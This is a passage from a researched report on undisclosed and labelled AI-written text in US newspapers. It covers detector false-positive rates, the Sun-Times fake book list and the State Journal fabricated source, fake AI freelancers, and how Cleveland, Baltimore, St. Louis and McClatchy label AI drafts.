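| 0.001% | Pangram's own figure for news | 2 | 0.01% |
| 0.08% | A 2025 comparison of detectors by Jabarian and Imas | 149 | 0.9% |
| 0.10% | The early opinion pieces | 187 | 1.1% |
| 0.23% | Upper end of the likely range for the early opinion pieces | 429 | 2.5% |
| 4.6% | Rate needed for half the flags to be wrong | 8,530 | 50% |

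For half of the flags to be wrong, Pangram would have to make mistakes about 46 times as often on local news as it did on the early opinion pieces. False positives are therefore unlikely to change the national figure much.

The same error rate makes a larger share of flags wrong where AI use is rare, and at a newspaper that never uses AI, every flag is wrong. Pangram flagged only 0.7% of news articles at the three national papers. If it falsely flags 0.1% of human-written articles, about one in seven of those flags is wrong. At a rate of 0.23%, about one in three is wrong.

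The 0.10% also comes from polished essays in national papers, which are very different from a high-school sports roundup. The biggest worry is that Pangram might mistake formulaic template stories for a model's work more often than it does essays. Running Pangram on template stories from before 2022 would test this. The ten reporters' older articles are limited evidence against it, because they include local news and sports and got almost no flags, but ten reporters is a small sample.

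Another possible problem is that the examples of human writing used to train Pangram may include some of the test articles. If so, Pangram would do better on those old essays than on new ones. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, discusses this objection to a similar test on old articles from the Pan African Review, and it applies equally to the early opinion pieces.

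Russell and colleagues also checked whether Pangram is biased toward certain topics. They found no significant difference in flags between topics in the 2022 opinion pieces, but large differences in 2025. They take this as a sign that the topic differences reflect real AI use. But the 2022 group had only five flags, too few to reveal much of a pattern.

Maryland Today lists four of the audit's authors as affiliated with Pangram, including Max Spero and Bradley Emi, two of its founders. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a finding that undisclosed AI is widespread. The researchers have released their code and links to the articles, so others can rerun the analysis with a different detector.

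### A second detector and outside tests

The researchers ran a small check of Pangram's labels using GPTZero, a competing detector. They gave it 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second.

The two detectors would probably give similar national rates while disagreeing about thousands of individual articles. GPTZero would label about a fifth of the AI-generated articles as human-written, which on its own would suggest that the 9.1% is too high. But it also flagged ten of the 500 human-written articles, and 2% of all the articles in that category is about 3,400. If the 1,000 articles are typical, GPTZero would flag around 11,000 articles in the full sample, or 5.9%. That figure excludes mixed articles, which the comparison left out. If GPTZero also flagged all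 of those, the total would be 9.8%.

Outside researchers have since tested Pangram on human writing and found very few false flags. In Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports two flags on 20,100 older web pages. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts, some of them news articles. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Pangram as the best performer in a comparison of several detectors by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, whose rate appears in the table.

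A study of essays by applicants to a master's program raises the most doubt about the audit. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that Pangram wrongly labeled at least one essay "AI" for 0.3% of people who applied before ChatGPT. The rate per essay was lower, since each applicant submitted several. Counting "mixed" labels as well made the error rate much higher, and mixed articles make up 43% of the audit's flags. The check on early opinion pieces counted mixed labels and found only five flags, but local newspaper articles may be more like applicants' essays than like New York Times columns.

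Most of these tests used version 3 or 4 of Pangram, while the audit used version 2.0, so the tests support the audit's general approach more than its exact numbers.

Detectors also miss AI text, especially from new models, which would make 9.1% too low. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts, then trained their own detectors on the older models and tested them on the newer ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5. Pangram missed most of the rewrites by a later model from Meta. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, halfway through the audit. If version 2.0 initially missed text by GPT-5, the audit undercounted AI text in its last few weeks.

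People can also disguise AI text with "humanizer" programs, which reword a model's output to evade detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites that had been through such a program.

### Newer data and cheaper checks

In June 2026, the researchers announced that their public dashboard now included articles published up to June 12 and that they had rescored the 2025 articles with Pangram 3.3 (AI News Audit, 2026). The announcement gives no new national rate, so the 9.1% from summer 2025 remains the main figure.

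Other surveys are hard to compare directly. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT rewrote or revised about 2.5% of articles at the Turkish news outlets it covers, but it uses a different detector. AI is far more common on the English-language web as a whole, where the firm Graphite estimates that about half of new articles are mainly AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

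General-purpose language models can now do the same job as Pangram. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on 1,000 recent news articles and found that they agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93% to 98% of them. The team overlaps with the audit's and includes a Pangram employee. One of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents in the tests, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price. At those rates, checking another 186,507 articles would cost about $5,000 with the model and $70,000 with Pangram.

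Readers and rival journalists are already checking individual articles. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) describes people using the detector to expose AI text in publications including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. This checking makes it riskier for newspapers to leave AI text unlabeled, but it will also produce some false accusations. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a newspaper that publishes 10,000 articles a year and never uses AI should expect about ten false flags. Its editor will need reporters' notes and drafts to answer them.

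## The Chicago Sun-Times and the Wisconsin State Journal: AI text nobody disclosed

The audit measured how much AI text newspapers print without a label, but it couldn't show how that text gets past the people who are supposed to check it. Two newspapers had to explain this publicly in 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times after it printed a summer supplement that recommended books that don't exist, and the Wisconsin State Journal after it ran a front-page story with a made-up source.

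### The summer supplement

The supplement was called "Heat Index", and one freelancer, Marco Buscaglia of Chicago, produced most of it. He started writing it in February 2025, with a March deadline, for King Features, a Hearst company that supplies newspapers with comics, puzzles and columns. He had no particular city in mind and didn't know which newspapers would run the section, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*. For the reading list, he considered checking Goodreads, a book-review site, or calling local bookstores, but asked a chatbot instead. He later couldn't remember whether it was ChatGPT or Claude.

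Of the 15 books on the summer reading list, 10 do not exist, CBS News reported in *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist*. The list attributed them to real authors. For example, it credited the best-selling novelist Isabel Allende with "Tidewater Dreams", which she never wrote. Other articles in the section had similar problems. One about hammocks quoted a professor of leisure studies and cited her paper in an academic journal, but the technology news site 404 Media searched the journal and found nothing by her.

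According to Fortune (2025), King Features said it had a strict policy against using AI to create material and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his AI use. The company did not say in that statement whether one of its editors had read the list. Looking up 15 titles online takes about 15 minutes. A single check by King Features would have covered every paper that bought the section, with less work than if each paper had checked separately.

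Victor Lim, an executive at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media that nobody at his company had reviewed the section and that the company had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features. "We falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this," he said. The Philadelphia Inquirer's news staff had no part in editing or producing the section either, according to the newspaper's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025).

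Readers couldn't see any of this. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) pointed out that the cover said "Chicago Sun-Times" and did not mention King Features. The Inquirer's edition had the Inquirer's name on the cover. The reading list had no byline, although Buscaglia's name was on most of the other articles.

The Inquirer published the section on Thursday, May 15, and the Sun-Times on Sunday, May 18. A book podcaster noticed the invented titles and posted about them on Threads. Another user shared the story on Bluesky, where it spread quickly, and by Tuesday Buscaglia had confessed to 404 Media. "On me 100 percent and I'm completely embarrassed," he said in an article that Miller (2025) excerpted on his Illinois politics site in *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)*. The false list had been in print for five days in Philadelphia and two in Chicago. One commenter on Miller's post recalled thinking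 on Sunday night that the writing sounded like AI. That suspicion went no further, whereas it is easy to prove to other people that a book doesn't exist.

The Sun-Times first replied at 10:17 on Tuesday morning. It said that the section "is not editorial content" and that its newsroom had neither created nor approved it, according to Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*. The newsroom had indeed not been involved, but readers had seen only the paper's name. A fuller statement later that day, which Miller reproduced, confirmed that a freelancer had used an AI agent. The paper also called it "equally unacceptable" that it had not told readers the section came from outside. It removed the section from its electronic edition and promised not to charge subscribers for it.

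King Features stopped working with Buscaglia. The Sun-Times made two new rules: licensed material must meet the paper's own editorial standards, and the paper must label it as third-party content. Editors following the first rule would probably have caught the fake books. Under the second, readers would have known that King Features supplied the section, but not that a chatbot wrote part of it, because King Features didn't know.

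Gabriel Escobar, the Inquirer's editor, called the AI use a "serious breach" of the paper's policies and said the paper was looking at better ways to vet supplements. Its current AI policy, which dates from that December, includes the clause about suppliers following compatible principles.

Money was part of the background. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, wrote in an apology quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* that these pages ran instead of the summer entertainment coverage that Sun-Times staff had produced for years. The newsroom's union complained that sixty-plus pages of outside content threatened its members' jurisdiction and the paper's relationship with its audience. Buscaglia was under pressure too. A buyer who orders 64 pages mostly from one person should expect some shortcuts, and he told The Atlantic that people who want this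 much content "know that I can't write 48 stories" (excerpted in Capitol Fax's *The Atlantic takes a look at the Sun-Times AI fiasco*, 2025).

### The front-page story in Madison

The State Journal's story came from a staff reporter, Audrey Korte, not an outside supplier. It covered plans to redevelop the Brayton Lot, a city-owned parking lot three blocks from the state Capitol. The paper took the original down, but a local blogger, Retiring Guy (2025), had already copied its opening under the date July 11, a Friday. According to that opening, two development teams had submitted proposals.

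The City of Madison had announced that three teams submitted bids by the July 9 deadline, and it had posted the proposals on its website. The State Journal's different count may have an innocent explanation, and it may not be among the errors the paper corrected, but anyone could have checked the story against the city's website. City Cast Madison's *The Inside Story on the State Journal's AI Scandal* (2025) describes more serious problems, including AI-generated quotes and false details of the development plans.

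The paper replaced the story on the Sunday it appeared in print. If that was July 13, the original had been online for about two days. Shreiner does not say who noticed the problem. Isthmus, another Madison news organization, reported it first. The State Journal was more candid in its disclaimer than the Sun-Times was in its first reply, because it immediately told readers that unauthorized AI use had produced a fabricated source. But people who had only the printed front page could not have seen the disclaimer that day.

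Korte gave her account to Isthmus in an interview published by late September. The software Lee had installed was Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and Korte said she had received no training or written policy on using it.

Both accounts could be true. Installing a program doesn't authorize every use of it, and a newspaper doesn't need an AI policy to forbid made-up quotes. Korte was responsible for checking that her source existed, whatever software she used. But "unauthorized" implies that some uses were authorized, and Korte says nobody had told her which. The State Journal could settle this by publishing whatever rule its staff had in July 2025.

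The disclaimer also doesn't explain how the story reached the front page. Either an editor read it and missed the fabricated source, or no editor read it carefully. In The Daily Cardinal's *Madison media organizations weigh ethical AI usage in journalism* (2025), Judith Davidoff, the editor of Isthmus, said that newsrooms everywhere have too few people for strong editing teams. Tomás Dodds, the journalism professor, called the case "an organizational failure" in the same article. He has a point, but better training would have helped only if Korte had followed it. An editor who asked for the source's phone number might have stopped the story either way.

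The State Journal fired Korte. The clearest change of rules came at its competitor, Isthmus, where Davidoff decided the paper needed an AI policy. Dodds led two sessions with her staff on how they did and did not want to use AI, then drafted the policy. His university lab has also worked on AI guidelines with PBS Wisconsin and Wisconsin Public Radio, according to Public Tech Media Lab's *At the Intersection of Journalism and AI*.

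Lee extended its use of AI. Its largest Missouri paper, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, started publishing AI-generated content in early 2026, according to Gateway Journalism Review's *Post-Dispatch moves print deadlines earlier, launches AI-generated content*. The paper also moved its print deadlines 90 minutes earlier, so front-page copy is now due at 3:30 p.m., which leaves less time to check late stories.

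In both cities, the announced penalty was against the writer. That was fair, since Buscaglia and Korte each let a false statement through. But it does not add the missing check between writer and reader, so another hurried writer could use the same tools and make the same mistake.

### Earlier cases and fake freelancers

Suppliers had caused trouble before. In November 2023 the technology site Futurism found that some product reviews on Sports Illustrated's website were credited to authors who did not seem to exist. One author's photo was for sale on a site that sells AI-generated headshots. According to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), the magazine's publisher, Arena Group, blamed a contractor, AdVon Commerce. AdVon insisted that people had written all the reviews, but two sources told Futurism that AI had written some of the content. Arena admitted only that AdVon's writers had used pen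 names. It removed the reviews and ended the partnership.

A little over a week after Futurism's article, Arena fired two top executives, according to On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The timing alone doesn't show that the reviews were the reason. That same year, Gannett paused its experiment with AI-written sports stories after people found errors in them.

In 2024, a reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a local paper in Wyoming, used AI to write stories with invented quotes. Two of the stories misquoted the state's governor, Mark Gordon. Fortune (2024) reported that his staff learned of the fake quotes only when a reporter from a competing paper asked about them. A school principal or a shop owner, who has no staff to follow press coverage, is less likely to find out about a fake quote.

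In other cases, someone invents a journalist, often with an AI-generated photo, and emails editors a story idea. If an editor accepts it, a language model writes the article and the person behind the name collects the fee. Because the model does the writing, one person can pitch many editors with little effort.

The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news outlet, published a column of this kind on April 7, 2026. Kevin Edwards, who edits its opinion section, saw nothing odd about the text. He became suspicious when the author sent an invoice under a different name. The social media links in the author's emails were dead or nonexistent, and another editor had already caught the same person. Edwards told readers "the mistake was mine" and removed the column. He also pulled three columns he had planned to run, and the outlet began writing an AI policy and organizing training.

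Wired, a technology magazine, had caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard after an unusual request for payment. Payment can expose such a scheme because the money has to reach a real person. Wired admitted that it had not fact-checked Blanchard's story properly. Business Insider, which had also published her, investigated its archive and removed 38 essays in all.

Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor in Toronto, exposed another suspect freelancer, Victoria Goldiee, by calling people she had quoted. Several said they had never spoken to her, and four publications, including the Guardian, removed her articles. Nuñez interviewed Hune-Brown about the case in *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* and expressed surprise at how common AI freelancers have become. These schemes particularly threaten small outlets that rely on outside writers and have no time to call the writers'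 sources.

The most recent case is the Washington Sun, which said on December 7, 2026, that it had found "a number of recent stories" that broke its ban on using AI to write or edit, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*. It took some of them down, replacing at least one with an editor's note, and edited others to remove "any suspected AI-generated content". The word "suspected" suggests that the Sun wasn't sure which sentences a model had written, as one would expect if nobody had kept a record. Cutting the suspect passages makes a story comply with the policy, but it doesn't tell earlier readers what they read unless the outlet adds a note to each story.

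### What gives undisclosed text away

The Chicago case might suggest that undisclosed AI text comes to light when an outsider notices a mistake, and Tobitt's list can be used to test this roughly. Counting all the Blanchard articles as one case, the list describes 23 cases up to September 2026 in which an outlet or a journalist published text that AI had written or altered, or reportedly had. The table sorts them by what seems to have exposed the AI use.

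| What exposed it | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False facts or quotes | 7 | The Sun-Times' invented books |
| A fake or doubtful author | 7 | The Mississippi Free Press column |
| Writing style or an AI detector | 4 | A Wall Street Journal opinion piece |
| Chatbot text left in by accident | 3 | A Facebook post by Bristol Live |
| Text copied from another outlet | 1 | A New York Times book review |
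| Unclear | 1 | CNET's financial explainers |

Some of these cases could go in another row, and the list is international and mostly covers well-known titles. But fewer than a third of the cases involve false facts or quotes, even though the list is meant to record what went wrong. The claim about mistakes is therefore too narrow. Nearly every case had some visible flaw, but it was as likely to involve the author's identity as the facts.

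The flaw can be crude. Bristol Live, a British regional news site, published a post containing a chatbot's offer to "generate some alternative headlines", which an editor would have seen by reading to the end.

Sometimes an insider noticed the problem. Edwards found the Mississippi column's author himself, and Wired acted on its own doubts about a payment. Outsiders matter more when the text has already got past everyone at the paper, as in Chicago, where they happened to include people who know a lot about books. Many readers would know enough to question an invented novel by a famous writer, but an invented remark at a zoning meeting may not reach anyone who could.

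The four cases in the style row all date from March 2026 or later and involve articles by outside contributors. In August, social media users suspected that Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, had used AI for his Wall Street Journal column. The detector Pangram rated it 100% AI. Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI but denied that it wrote the whole piece. The paper's opinion editor defended the column as Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". That same month, the Financial Times put a note on a Harvard professor's column saying that AI had condensed his draft, which broke the paper's rules. Neither column was faulted for factual errors.

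Detectors may therefore be starting to expose AI text that contains no obvious mistake. So far they have mainly caught prominent people, whose columns attract readers willing to run a check. Edwards dismissed detectors as unreliable, but tests of Pangram suggest that it would rarely have flagged a human columnist's work as AI. A small newsroom could reasonably use a detector to decide which new writers to call.

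### Why accurate AI text stays hidden

These cases reveal little about AI text that is accurate and has a real author's name on it, because a correct 300-word story on a road closure doesn't prompt an exposé. The national audit implies that nearly 16,500 flagged articles ran without a disclosure in a single summer, while Tobitt's list has 23 cases in almost four years. The two can't be compared exactly, since one case may cover dozens of articles, but most undisclosed AI text clearly never becomes a scandal.

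CNET, a technology news site, is a useful exception because it checked all its AI-drafted articles. From November 2022 it published 77 financial explainers that editors had built from AI drafts. After critics found factual errors in one, the site audited all 77 and corrected 41. Its editor said only a small number needed substantial correction. The other 36 needed no correction at all, so a search for errors would never have revealed that AI had drafted them. Many of the 41 might also have gone uncorrected if critics had not noticed the first.

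An example with partly invented numbers shows how far scandals can mislead. The audit found a hallucination in 41% of undisclosed AI-generated articles, so out of 1,000 such articles, about 410 would contain one and 590 would not. If outsiders exposed one in 100 of the articles with a hallucination and one in 1,000 of the others, they would expose about 4.1 of the first group and 0.6 of the second. Around 87% of the exposed articles would contain a hallucination, compared with 41% of all the articles. Someone who knew only the scandals would think AI text far less accurate than it is, and would not know how much of it there was, since about 995 of the 1,000 articles would have gone unnoticed.

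A publisher might learn from Chicago and Madison that checking facts would prevent most scandals. By the same numbers, if editors removed every hallucination but still added no labels, outsiders would expose about one article in 1,000 instead of nearly five, a drop of almost four-fifths. Readers would benefit from the checking, but the publisher would have even less reason to tell them that a model wrote the text.

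## The Cleveland Plain Dealer: AI drafts with a label

The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, uses a language model to draft some of its local news and labels at least some of the results. The paper publishes online as Cleveland.com and belongs to the Advance Local chain. Its editor, Chris Quinn, defends AI drafting in letters to readers and wants other papers to adopt it.

### From a reporter's notes to an article

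In October 2025 Quinn advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" at $65,000 to $70,000 a year, according to Advance Local's *AI Rewrite Specialist*. The title refers to the old rewrite desk, where journalists in the office took phone calls from reporters in the field and wrote the stories. Quinn hired Joshua Newman, who had covered the University of Texas for a news site in Austin. Newman was producing stories by mid-January 2026, as Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reports in *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

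*An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (Oremus and Nover, Washington Post, 2026) gives the fullest account of the process. A reporter gathers facts and quotes, types them up and sends them to the rewrite editor, who prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into a full draft. The editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final read before publication. For the simplest stories, the reporter only forwards a press release.

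Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, west of Cleveland, sent the desk her notes on the possible repossession of 41 county sheriff's cruisers. The notes became a 600-word article. "I still decide what the news is and what the tone should be," she told the Post.

The desk grew out of the newsroom's earlier experiment with software that searches websites for story leads and helps with first drafts. The experiment partly backfired because, according to CJR, the software found more stories than the editors expected, and reporters ended up typing more than ever.

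### Which stories get the label

Labelled articles carry the "Advance Local Express Desk" byline next to the reporter's name and end with a note citing "assistance from AI tools" and staff review. Oremus and Nover report that every AI-drafted article has this note.

CJR describes a narrower rule, under which the byline includes the Express Desk only when the reporter did minimal work, such as forwarding a press release or a meeting transcript. If she did the reporting and the model wrote the article from her notes, the byline has only her name.

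Both accounts could be right if the note at the bottom also appears on stories with an ordinary byline. Quinn's comments to CJR suggest it may not. He compared AI to Microsoft Excel and pointed out that newspapers never told readers when they had used a spreadsheet. By that reasoning, the Plain Dealer, one of the papers best known for labelling AI drafts, could run the school board story described earlier without any label, even though a model wrote it from a reporter's two pages of notes.

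The comparison with Excel is weak because a spreadsheet doesn't write sentences and can't misquote anyone. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the rewrite desk, told CJR that the model makes things up. She and her colleagues have found that it is most likely to get quotes wrong.

If CJR is right, the Express Desk byline mainly means that nobody did much reporting. That is worth knowing, perhaps more than which software wrote the sentences, but readers would have to guess it because a byline with a reporter's name suggests the opposite.

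### Quinn's case for AI drafts

The Plain Dealer's newsroom had about 400 employees in the late 1990s and has 71 today. Quinn argues that a staff of that size should spend its time on work a model can't do. He wrote in a letter to readers on February 14, 2026, that taking writing away from reporters had "freed up an extra workday for them each week", which they spend interviewing people in person and meeting sources for coffee. Kennedy (2026) quotes the letter at length in *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch*.

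Quinn also says AI has let the paper return to suburbs it had largely abandoned. The paper closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago, and the desk mostly handles short, simple stories from Lorain, Lake and Geauga counties. He told Oremus and Nover that AI was already improving the paper's finances and helping it keep staff. His main figure is more than 10 million page views in 2025 for stories an AI tool made from the paper's podcasts.

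The return to the suburbs is the best supported of these claims, because anyone can look up the stories. The only evidence for the extra workday is statements by Quinn and Atassi, who have published no time records. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the workload. Reporters in the three counties must now file four stories a day, or 20 a week. If they keep one day free for meeting people, they must file five on each of the other days, which leaves 96 minutes per story in an eight-hour day. Atassi told CJR that reporters produce the same number of stories as before, so the quota may apply only to the suburban reporters or include very short items.

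The subheading of Oremus and Nover's March article in the Post credits the push for AI drafts with "boosting traffic", but the 10 million views went to podcast stories, and all of them came before the rewrite desk existed. At the invented rate of one cent a view used earlier, those views would have earned $100,000, enough to pay the rewrite specialist, but they don't show that the specialist's own stories earn anything.

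Drown's work is the best example of what Quinn hopes for. An AI tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings alerted her to overcrowding at a high school. She wrote that story herself, then a longer feature on how growth was straining a small farming community. The tool helped her find a story, but Atassi gives a better example of how the rewrite desk helped, by giving Drown time to sit at kitchen tables with Lorain County residents who feared losing farmland to industry.

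### What other journalists object to

Much of the anger was about Quinn's tone. He began his letter with a job applicant who had withdrawn from a reporting fellowship after learning that it involved no writing, and later advised students to skip journalism degrees. Lionel Barber, a former editor of the Financial Times, called the idea "beyond dumb". Philip Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, said an editor who wanted to take writing away from reporters should resign.

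A more substantial objection is that writing is part of reporting. Kennedy, who teaches journalism at Northeastern University, says writing gives him a chance to make sense of what he has gathered. A commenter on his article added that reporters often first notice the holes in a story when they try to write it. A reporter who struggles to explain how a town will pay for a new road may realize that she never asked, but she may not notice the gap if a model turns her notes into smooth paragraphs.

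Quinn responds that the paper's in-depth stories are still written mainly by people, and that the experiment should show where a story becomes too complex for the desk. Gina Chua, who studies AI and journalism at the City University of New York, told CJR that AI can plausibly write simple stories, especially if a person reads them before publication. That seems right for a story about an ice carving festival, but it is less clear for one about a sheriff's department that might lose 41 cars. Nick Diakopoulos, a Northwestern University professor, told Oremus and Nover that AI tools struggle to judge whether a source is credible or what matters to a particular community.

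The American Press Institute, a nonprofit that advises news organizations, praised Quinn's openness in a column but said he had failed to explain how AI improves the journalism. The closest he comes to an explanation is the extra workday, which shows only that reporters have more time. The institute's newsletter *Being ‘Team Human’ when talking about AI* reported that many journalists felt the plan would turn them into "mere stenographers". It urged editors to talk about AI with more respect for what reporters do.

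Four current and former Plain Dealer journalists told Oremus and Nover anonymously that AI had hurt quality and morale. One said that Quinn encouraged "unfettered use" of ChatGPT after the newsroom got a paid version in 2025, and that AI stories had few safeguards despite the paper's claims of thorough editing. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. Another employee's performance review criticized them for using too little AI. A third pointed out that the transcribing and proofreading Quinn wants to automate "used to be someone else's job". Quinn told CJR that he does not aim to replace journalists or reduce their number.

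These employees have reason to fear for their jobs, while Quinn has a project to defend. The drafts and their editing history could settle the dispute about safeguards, but the paper has not published them.

### What readers can learn from the note

If the sheriff's cruiser story carried the standard note, a reader would know that AI tools had some part in it and that someone on the staff had reviewed it. She wouldn't know which sentences came from Drown's notes and which the model had added to connect them, or whether the reviewer had checked the quotes against a recording or had only read the article through.

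The note also leaves out the newsroom's most useful finding, that the model fails most often on quotes. A better note might read, "AI drafted this story from the reporter's notes. She checked every quote against her recording." It would be about as long as the current one, and a reporter couldn't honestly sign it without checking the quotes.

Atassi told CJR in February that errors come up sometimes but none had been published. The desk was then about six weeks old, and no outside group has published a test of her claim. The labels would make such a test fairly easy, because fact-checkers could collect 100 Express Desk articles and compare their error rate with the one in the national audit. But if stories written from reporters' notes carry no label, the test would miss those stories, which are the most interesting ones to check.

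### A wrong byline and unlabelled videos

In September 2026, Cleveland.com mislabeled an Express Desk article as the work of Kaitlin Durbin, its government reporter, who was on her honeymoon when it appeared. The article reported that Cuyahoga County's law director was stepping down. Durbin said on X that she "did not write or review a word of it" (Dupré, 2026, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*). The paper removed her name and, in a correction, blamed a byline error.

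Quinn called it "a simple mistake" caused by a miscommunication between editors, and said the paper fixed it as soon as it saw Durbin's post. He may well be right, and nobody reported a factual error in the article. But in February he had promised that "reporters get the final say", and the named reporter had no say in this article. In its correction, the paper didn't tell readers who had checked the article instead. Durbin was one of the few people who could have spotted the mistake, because the byline looked normal to everyone else.

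Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI department co-opted a staffer's byline* (2026), a post on a journalism teacher's blog, argues that the damage extends to the paper's other work. Readers who distrusted the Express Desk could still rely on stories by a reporter they knew, but now they may wonder whether she wrote those herself. This worry is stronger if the paper publishes some AI drafts under a reporter's name alone.

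The paper labelled rewritten press releases, but it had already left other AI material unlabelled in the spring, including an imitation of one of its own journalists. In April, Cleveland.com began promoting its podcasts and stories on social media with AI-made videos. One featured T.T., a talking cartoon version of the Terminal Tower, a Cleveland landmark. Another showed animated versions of Quinn and a colleague discussing the legal age for marriage. Mahadevan (2026) reported in Poynter's newsletter that neither video had an AI disclosure. Awful Announcing (2026), a sports media site, describes a third video with an artificial version of a basketball podcast's host.

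Quinn told Axios reporter Sam Allard that the paper used AI because "we don't have resources to do it any other way". Awful Announcing objected that real video of the basketball host already existed and that cutting a clip from it takes minutes. Quinn also dismissed hostile comments as trolling and said the measure of the videos' success was "whether people watch them". A label has no value by that measure, since it can put viewers off but is unlikely to attract any.

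### Labels in Baltimore and St. Louis

The day before Quinn's letter, the Baltimore Sun printed two pages of political articles under the heading "AI Analysis". One article was about a speech by Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, and the other was about his quarrel with President Trump. In place of a byline, a note at the top said an AI tool had generated the articles at the Sun's request and staff had reviewed them. The note was clearer than the Cleveland label, and readers saw it before they started reading.

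The articles twice called Trump the "former president", more than a year into his second term. The newspaper's union asked how thorough the review could have been. The Objective's *When The Baltimore Sun can’t get journalists to lower their standards* (2026) describes the episode as part of a long fight between the union and the owners, who bought the paper in 2024. Since then, the union has shrunk from 55 members to 31. The union was not a neutral critic, but any reader could confirm the error. Labeling the use of software honestly did not make the claim of human review believable, and the paper did not name a reviewer whom readers could ask.

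In February 2026 the St. Louis Post-Dispatch added a "Community" section to its website, where software collects and repackages material from other websites with no human editor involved. An item on free pet licenses in the suburb of Hazelwood seems to have come from the city's own web pages. According to Gateway Journalism Review, small print near the bottom warned that the newsroom had not edited the item and that it "may have been generated using AI assistance". A more prominent note at the top of the section said the stories were free but did not mention AI.

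| | AI's role, as described to readers | Human check, as described to readers | Position of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland.com, July 2024 | Produced an initial draft | Staff reviewed and edited the story | End of article |
| Cleveland.com, early 2026 | Assisted in production | Staff reviewed the article | End of article, plus byline |
| Baltimore Sun, February 2026 | Generated the analysis | Staff reviewed it | Top of article |
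| Post-Dispatch, February 2026 | "May have" generated the item | None by the newsroom | Near the bottom |

Cleveland.com's wording became vaguer between 2024 and early 2026, as the paper expanded its use of AI drafts. By September, Dupré reports, the paper had changed the notice again without restoring the word "draft". The new notice said the "Cleveland.com Express Desk" used AI tools "to assist in producing content", which staff reviewed and edited.

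The Post-Dispatch's "may have" is the vaguest wording, because it would be true of any article. The paper's admission that nobody in the newsroom edited the text is more useful, since readers can respond by checking the city's website. David Carson, the photographer who leads the union there, compared the section to "journalism Russian roulette" and expected the software to publish something embarrassing or get the paper sued. Other staff worried that politicians could use it to place misleading claims on the paper's site.

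### Whether the labels cost readers

None of the three papers has published traffic or subscription figures from before and after it began labelling, so outsiders can't tell whether the labels drove readers away. Quinn told CJR that readers had mostly responded well and appreciated the paper's openness, but he gave no count, and editors hear mainly from people who care enough to write.

Most recorded criticism came from journalists, professors and unions. Ordinary users left many hostile comments on Cleveland.com's videos, but the videos had no label, and some users complained about that.

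The order of events also suggests that the label didn't cause the national outcry. Cleveland.com was already labelling AI drafts in July 2024, on stories such as one about a library's floral exhibit. Cleveland Scene, a local rival, wrote at the time that the practice was hardly "worthy of condemnation" and credited the paper for its clear label. The outcry came 19 months later, after Quinn had told reporters to stop writing and students to avoid journalism school.

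Even so, the Cleveland experience is weak evidence that labels drive away few readers. The note is at the bottom of the article, so readers see it only after the paper has counted the page view. It can't reduce that article's traffic, though it might make people less likely to return. The earlier example, in which a label put off one reader in four, would apply only if people saw the label before clicking, perhaps beside the headline on the home page.

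Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at the Reuters Institute, told Oremus and Nover that most people in surveys prefer journalism by humans, but that this could change if they find AI-drafted articles valuable. Advance Local could test this on its own site by showing the label beside the headline to a random half of visitors for a few months, then comparing how many people in each half clicked, came back and subscribed.

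## McClatchy: labels that vary with the union contract

In spring 2026, how McClatchy's newspapers labeled AI drafts depended largely on whether a paper's journalists had a union contract and what it let them refuse, whereas in Cleveland the editor decided. McClatchy owns about 30 newspapers across the country, including the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and the Kansas City Star. Chatham Asset Management, a New Jersey hedge fund, bought the company in 2020 after it went bankrupt.

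### How the content scaling agent works

In early 2026 McClatchy began introducing a "content scaling agent", which uses Anthropic's language model Claude to turn articles its papers have already published into new ones. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes the steps, partly from screenshots. A journalist gives the tool links to one or more McClatchy articles, picks up to five target audiences and chooses a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool writes a new version in the newspaper's house style. It can produce a bulleted "What to Know" summary, a short video script, or a "discover explainer" of 400 to 800 words with phrases meant to do well on Google.

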